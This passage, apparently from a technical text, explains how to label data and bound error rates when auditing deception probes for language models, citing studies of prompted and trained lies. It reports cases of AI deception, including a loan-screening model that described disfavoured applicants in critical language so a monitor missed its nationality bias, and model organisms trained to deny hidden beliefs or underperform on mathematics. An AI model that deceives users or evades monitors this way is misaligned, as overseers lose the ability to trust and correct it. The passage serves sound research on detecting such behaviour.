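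Species is a more serious source of correlation, because majority voting gives every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. If two attributes agree in 190 of the 200 species, only the other ten species can be used to distinguish them. Those ten have about 300 training photographs, but these are not 300 independent tests, because a model could recognise the ten species by their heads. Labelling more photographs of the same species would not help. The researcher needs more species in which the attributes differ, or labels that vary between birds of the same species.

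If many species share an attribute, this can also break its correlation with the background. Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary model misidentified 63 per cent of birds, compared with 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. Black wings occur in many species, so the models saw them against many backgrounds. An attribute found in only one species would have appeared against only one type of background, so its labels could not have distinguished the attribute from the background.

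## Labelling for an audit of dishonesty

Annotators who disagree about the colour of a bird's belly can look at the photograph again. Whether a language model was dishonest is harder to check, because it depends on what the model represented as true. Strategic deception also depends on what the model was trying to achieve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses the term for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

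Suppose an auditor has to report whether a probe detects strategic deception by a company's language model. She needs labelled cases to find the probe's direction, to choose a layer and a threshold, and to measure how often the probe errs. She needs fresh cases for the measurement, because a probe she picked for doing well on certain cases will usually do worse on others.

### Labels that come with the instructions

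Finding a direction may take almost no annotation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) labelled each training text by the instruction that came before it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) describe this method in *Did you lie?* and repeat it at the UK's AI Security Institute. The texts are simple factual statements, some preceded by an instruction to be honest and others by an instruction to deceive. Each statement breaks off five words before its end, and a probe is trained to distinguish the two kinds using the activations at the last five remaining tokens.

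*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points to a weakness of such labels. They record whether the instruction was deceptive, which is not the same as whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree in a share

½·[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of cases, where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. With rates of 2 and 95 per cent, the labels agree in 96.5 per cent of cases. Of 1,000 training texts, only about 35 could then show whether a probe detects lies or deceptive instructions, much as only the birds with mismatched wings and tails could separate those two attributes.

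*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt explains 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, more than the layer or the training data. The best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The probes for each kind were chosen using the test results, so an auditor would need labelled cases of each kind to make the same choice.

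### Choosing a layer and a threshold

A probe's score for a reply is its average output over the reply's tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for a threshold that 1 per cent of ordinary, honest replies would exceed, and reported that their probe then caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which took the 99th percentile of the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive replies in a set of role-playing scenarios, down from 96 per cent.

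Short replies could cause such a difference. Suppose 97 honest replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and three have five high-scoring tokens each. The short replies contain less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores is low. All three short replies score above it, so the false positive rate is 3 per cent instead of 1.

Even when a probe has a high AUC, the share of positive cases it catches can depend heavily on its threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests probes on agents that use tools, reports an AUC of 0.979 for detecting falsification. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. An auditor needs about 780 honest cases before the difference between those two false positive rates reaches twice its standard error.

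With few honest cases, she can't be sure what false positive rate her threshold gives. If she sets it at the highest of 100 honest scores, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true rate exceeds 1 per cent. With 299 honest scores, the chance falls to just below 5 per cent, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495.

Choosing the layer also uses up positives. Suppose 20 probes from different layers each catch 60 per cent of lies, and their errors are independent. If an auditor tests them all on ten lies, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one catches nine or more. The chance is smaller if the probes make similar errors, but the best probe's score is still too high on average. Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained probes on one to ten positives, kept their settings fixed in the main experiments because a researcher with so few would need them all for training.

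### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the auditor tests the finished probe on n new lies and it catches them all. If the true miss rate is m, this happens with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate that she can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

m ≈ 3/n.

Thirty lies without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent. By the same calculation, the auditor needs 299 honest replies without a false alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 1 per cent, and more if there are any false alarms.

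| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good probes often fail a test of the minimum size. A probe whose actual false positive rate is 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 299 honest replies.

The bound also assumes that the cases are independent draws from the situations the auditor cares about. Cooney and colleagues built a test set of about 5,000 replies to trivia questions, but these came from 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. A test of whether a probe works on new reasons for lying therefore has at most 64 independent cases. A probe that worked for all 64 could still fail for up to 4.6 per cent of similar prompts.

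### Sampling by probe score

When lies are rare, finding enough of them to label is hard. Suppose the model lies in 0.1 per cent of replies, and the auditor runs the probe on a million replies. The lies are distributed as follows, although she does not know this yet.

| Group | Replies | Lies | Prevalence | Lies expected in 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 40 |
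| The rest | 990,000 | about 200 | 0.02% | 0.1 |
| All replies | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Labelling 500 replies from the top group yields about 40 lies, while labelling 500 random replies yields about 0.5 on average. The 40 lies are useful for training a better probe or studying how the model lies. Their count also gives a fair estimate of how common lies are in the top group.

Labels from the top group don't show how many lies the probe misses. If the auditor labels 500 of the remaining replies and finds no lies, 0.6 per cent of the remaining replies, or about 5,900, could still be lies. The 800 lies in the top group would then be only 12 per cent of the total, although the true share in this example is 80 per cent.

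To show that the top group contains at least half of the lies, she has to establish that the rest contains at most 800. That takes about 3,700 labelled examples from the rest, none of them a lie. Even though the probe is as good as the table says, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will be a lie, and then she has to label more.

She must also weight the groups by their size. If she labels 500 replies from each of the two groups and finds 40 lies, the raw share is 4 per cent, 40 times the true prevalence. To correct the estimate, she multiplies the share of lies in each group by that group's share of all replies, then adds the results.

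### When the labeller makes mistakes

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that a labeller recognises 90 per cent of lies and wrongly calls 1 per cent of honest replies lies. Among 100,000 random replies there are 100 lies, and the labeller finds 90 of them but also labels 999 of the 99,900 honest replies as lies. Only 90 of the 1,089 replies labelled as lies, or about 8 per cent, are lies.

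Sampling by score reduces this problem in the top group. Among 500 replies there, the labeller finds 36 of the 40 lies and mislabels about five honest replies as lies, so 89 per cent of the positive labels are correct. A sample of 500 replies from outside that group would probably contain no lies, but the labeller would still mark about five as lies, so the auditor couldn't get the clean sample that the previous calculation relied on. A second labeller could check the positive labels, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes.

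Asking the model to confess is a poor substitute for labelling. Cooney and colleagues put 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours to Llama-3.3-70B. The model confessed on seven or eight questions per behaviour, although it had not been trained to show any of them. Two Qwen models confessed on none or one.

If the auditor knows the labeller's error rates, she can correct the estimated prevalence. Let s be the share of lies that the labeller recognises, f the share of honest replies that get the wrong label, and π the true prevalence. The share of replies labelled as lies is q = sπ + f(1 − π), so

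π = (q − f)/(s − f).

In the example q is 1.089 per cent, and the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.001, which is correct. But when lies are rare, the estimate depends heavily on f. If she takes f to be 1 per cent when it is really 1.1 per cent, her estimate is 0.21 per cent, twice the true value. If f is really 0.9 per cent, her estimate is slightly below zero. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 40,000 replies known to be honest. In the top group, the same mistake changes the estimate only from 8.0 to 8.1 per cent.

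### Confirmed lies and unchecked replies

An auditor may start with a few confirmed lies and many replies that nobody has checked. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning. The simplest approach treats every unchecked reply as honest. If 0.1 per cent of replies are lies, this approach mislabels at most that share, so it hardly affects the difference of means.

If the confirmed lies are a random sample of all lies, the auditor can also recover probabilities. Let c be the share of lies that someone has confirmed. For a reply with activation x,

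P(confirmed | x) = c·P(lie | x).

A classifier that predicts confirmed lies therefore ranks replies in the same order as one that predicts all lies. If 50 of about 1,000 lies are confirmed, c is 0.05. A reply with a 2 per cent chance of being a confirmed lie then has a 40 per cent chance of being a lie.

Confirmed lies are rarely a random sample, because some lies are easier to catch than others. If people confirm 20 per cent of clumsy lies and 1 per cent of skilful ones, the classifier scores a clumsy lie 20 times as high as a skilful one that is equally certain to be a lie. Better labels for the clumsy lies would not correct this.

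Unchecked replies are also unreliable for measuring false alarms at strict thresholds. Suppose a probe catches half of the 1,000 lies in a million replies and raises 500 false alarms. If the auditor treats every alarm on an unchecked reply as false, she counts about 975 false alarms instead of 500, because 475 of the lies the probe caught are unconfirmed.

### A few human labels and many automatic ones

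Another way to save labels is to let a language model judge all the replies and use people to measure its errors. *Prediction-powered inference*, as this approach is known, corrects the judge's average verdict by its average error on a small labelled sample. Let Y be the human label, 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, and let J be the judge's verdict. With N replies that only the judge has seen and n that people have labelled too, the estimated prevalence is

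(λ/N)·Σ J + (1/n)·Σ (Y − λJ),

where the first sum is over the N replies and the second over the n. The number λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge flags 12 per cent of 10,000 replies. People label another 200 replies and flag 20 of them, while the judge flags 26. The judge's share is 3 percentage points too high in this sample, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 9 per cent. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, as long as the human labels are right and the 200 replies are a random sample.

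The number of labels this saves depends on the correlation r between judge and human. With the best λ and a very large N, the variance of the estimate is (1 − r²)·Var(Y)/n, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction r². A judge that catches 90 per cent of lies and flags 1 per cent of honest replies saves 80 per cent of the labels when half of the replies are lies. When only 0.1 per cent of replies are lies, the same judge saves 7 per cent, because most of its flags are false alarms.

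In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) improve the method by dividing the cases into groups, for instance by the judge's score. They estimate each group separately, with its own λ, and weight the results by group size. They prove that if each group gets labels in proportion to its size, the variance for large samples is never higher than without groups.

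Dividing the labels unequally among the groups can reduce the variance further. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to its share of all cases times the standard deviation of Y − λJ within it. In tests on the quality of machine-written summaries, with ten groups and an approximation of this rule, 300 human ratings combined with the judge gave about as precise an estimate as 600 without it.

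Suppose the auditor of the million replies has no judge and uses only the two groups of probe scores. The rule then assigns about 16 per cent of the labels to the top group and 84 per cent to the rest. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the overall prevalence is 0.053 percentage points, compared with 0.064 if each group gets 500 labels and 0.100 for a random sample. The best allocation for estimating prevalence is therefore quite different from the best one for finding lies.

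But even 0.053 is half of the true prevalence, and the usual confidence interval would be misleading. The rest gets about 840 labels, which include no lies 85 per cent of the time. The sample variance there is then zero, so the interval is calculated as if the rest certainly contained no lies. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for large samples. For the rest, the auditor should use the 3/n bound, which allows a prevalence of up to 0.36 per cent.

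### Which cases are strategic deception?

All these methods assume that someone can say which replies are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples of strategic deception they would need, because labelling an example requires a judgement about the model's beliefs and goals.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that screens loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired this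 habit without any such plan. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the monitor can detect.

Role-play is another reason to doubt the labels. In one MASK scenario, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility beneath the White House and has reason to hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a thriller, describing its posture and pulse. MASK labels the answer dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character is not trying to deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often named AI researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They caution that the question itself may draw attention to how artificial the scenario is.

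A model may also give a false answer because it is following instructions. In an early version of another test, a user says that a correct answer will help them make a biological weapon, and asks for only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which makes it unlikely that the answer was meant to deceive the user.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", asking Gemini to stop role-playing was enough. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed its belief about itself, in which case its answers were honest.

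Labelling rules can also miss deception. In a MASK scenario about a church with a rodent problem, the model admitted that the staff knew about the rodents but invented reassuring details. MASK checks only one statement, so it counted the reply as honest. Smith and colleagues found low overall agreement between MASK's labels and those of a language model that judged the whole transcript.

These doubts apply to whole classes of examples, so collecting more examples from the same scenarios would not remove them. They also apply to Tyagi and Heimersheim's dishonesty results, which used MASK.

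### Workarounds and an attempt to verify beliefs

One response is to detect lies, defined as any statements the model believes to be false, instead of strategic deception. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) take this approach with Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies. Lies are easier to produce than strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues point out that the label still depends on the model's beliefs, and that it's unclear whether fiction counts as lying.

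Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But a researcher who relies on this will label silent deception as honest, and a probe might learn to detect the written plan rather than the deception itself. Smith and colleagues also consider training models to deceive, though this may produce only a reflex. Another option they consider is studying deception in realistic tasks, where a model's actions reveal more about its beliefs but have more competing explanations. They say a detector trained on simple lies may well work on strategic ones, but nobody can test this without examples of strategic lies.

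They also suggest tests that don't require a label for each statement. Two equally capable models could play a game that rewards lying, with only one of them given a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. Over about 100 games, a win rate of 60 per cent would be two standard errors above 50 per cent. However, a detector could succeed by learning which role in the game tends to lie.

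Cooney and colleagues tried to answer the objections with 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One kind believes the user is a woman and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, for example by making the model use the feminine form when translating a sentence into French. Models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60 per cent of such cases for one base model and 78 per cent for the other.

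They tested several detectors on these models and on models that had only been prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies passed as honest, so guessing gives 0.50. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
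| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall in the first row comes from the threshold. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary replies, and finding a better one would require labelled lies of the new kind.

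A language model that read the written reasoning did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to how they selected the lies, since they kept only those that the reasoning revealed. They describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The lies that researchers can verify may therefore be the easiest to detect.

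The test sets for the trained models were also small. The gender set had 78 questions that should produce a lie and 80 controls, and the set about underperforming on mathematics had 50 of each. A probe that made no errors on one pass through a set could still have a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent on the gender questions and 5.8 per cent on the mathematics questions.

### What 3,000 labels add

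In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated an audit to measure how much additional labels help. They trained small neural networks on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts from Liars' Bench to detect lies by four language models. In these transcripts, a prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model followed an instruction to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

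With the activations of one layer near the output, the average AUC was 0.92 with 100 labels and 0.98 with 3,000. Without activations, 3,000 labels gave an AUC of only 0.90, so access to a single layer improved the AUC more than a 30-fold increase in labels did. For Mistral, however, additional labels could make up for the missing activations. The label counts exclude the roughly 1,500 transcripts the researchers used to test each model's detector.

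The detectors did much worse on other kinds of lies. With the most labels and full access to the activations, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. More labels kept improving detection of the familiar kind but often worsened detection of new kinds. Average performance on new kinds held steady up to about 560 labels and then declined slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Consistent with this, the smallest drop in performance on Llama was for a kind of lie that can also involve such an instruction.

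The worst results were for models that choose a wrong answer when a question seems dangerous, with an AUC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. Some of these labels may be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the supposedly correct answers for the Llama transcripts, it flagged 34 per cent of the labels for lies and 13 per cent of those for honest replies as wrong. Even if every flagged label were wrong, a perfect detector would still have an AUC of about 0.77, so labelling errors alone cannot explain the failure.
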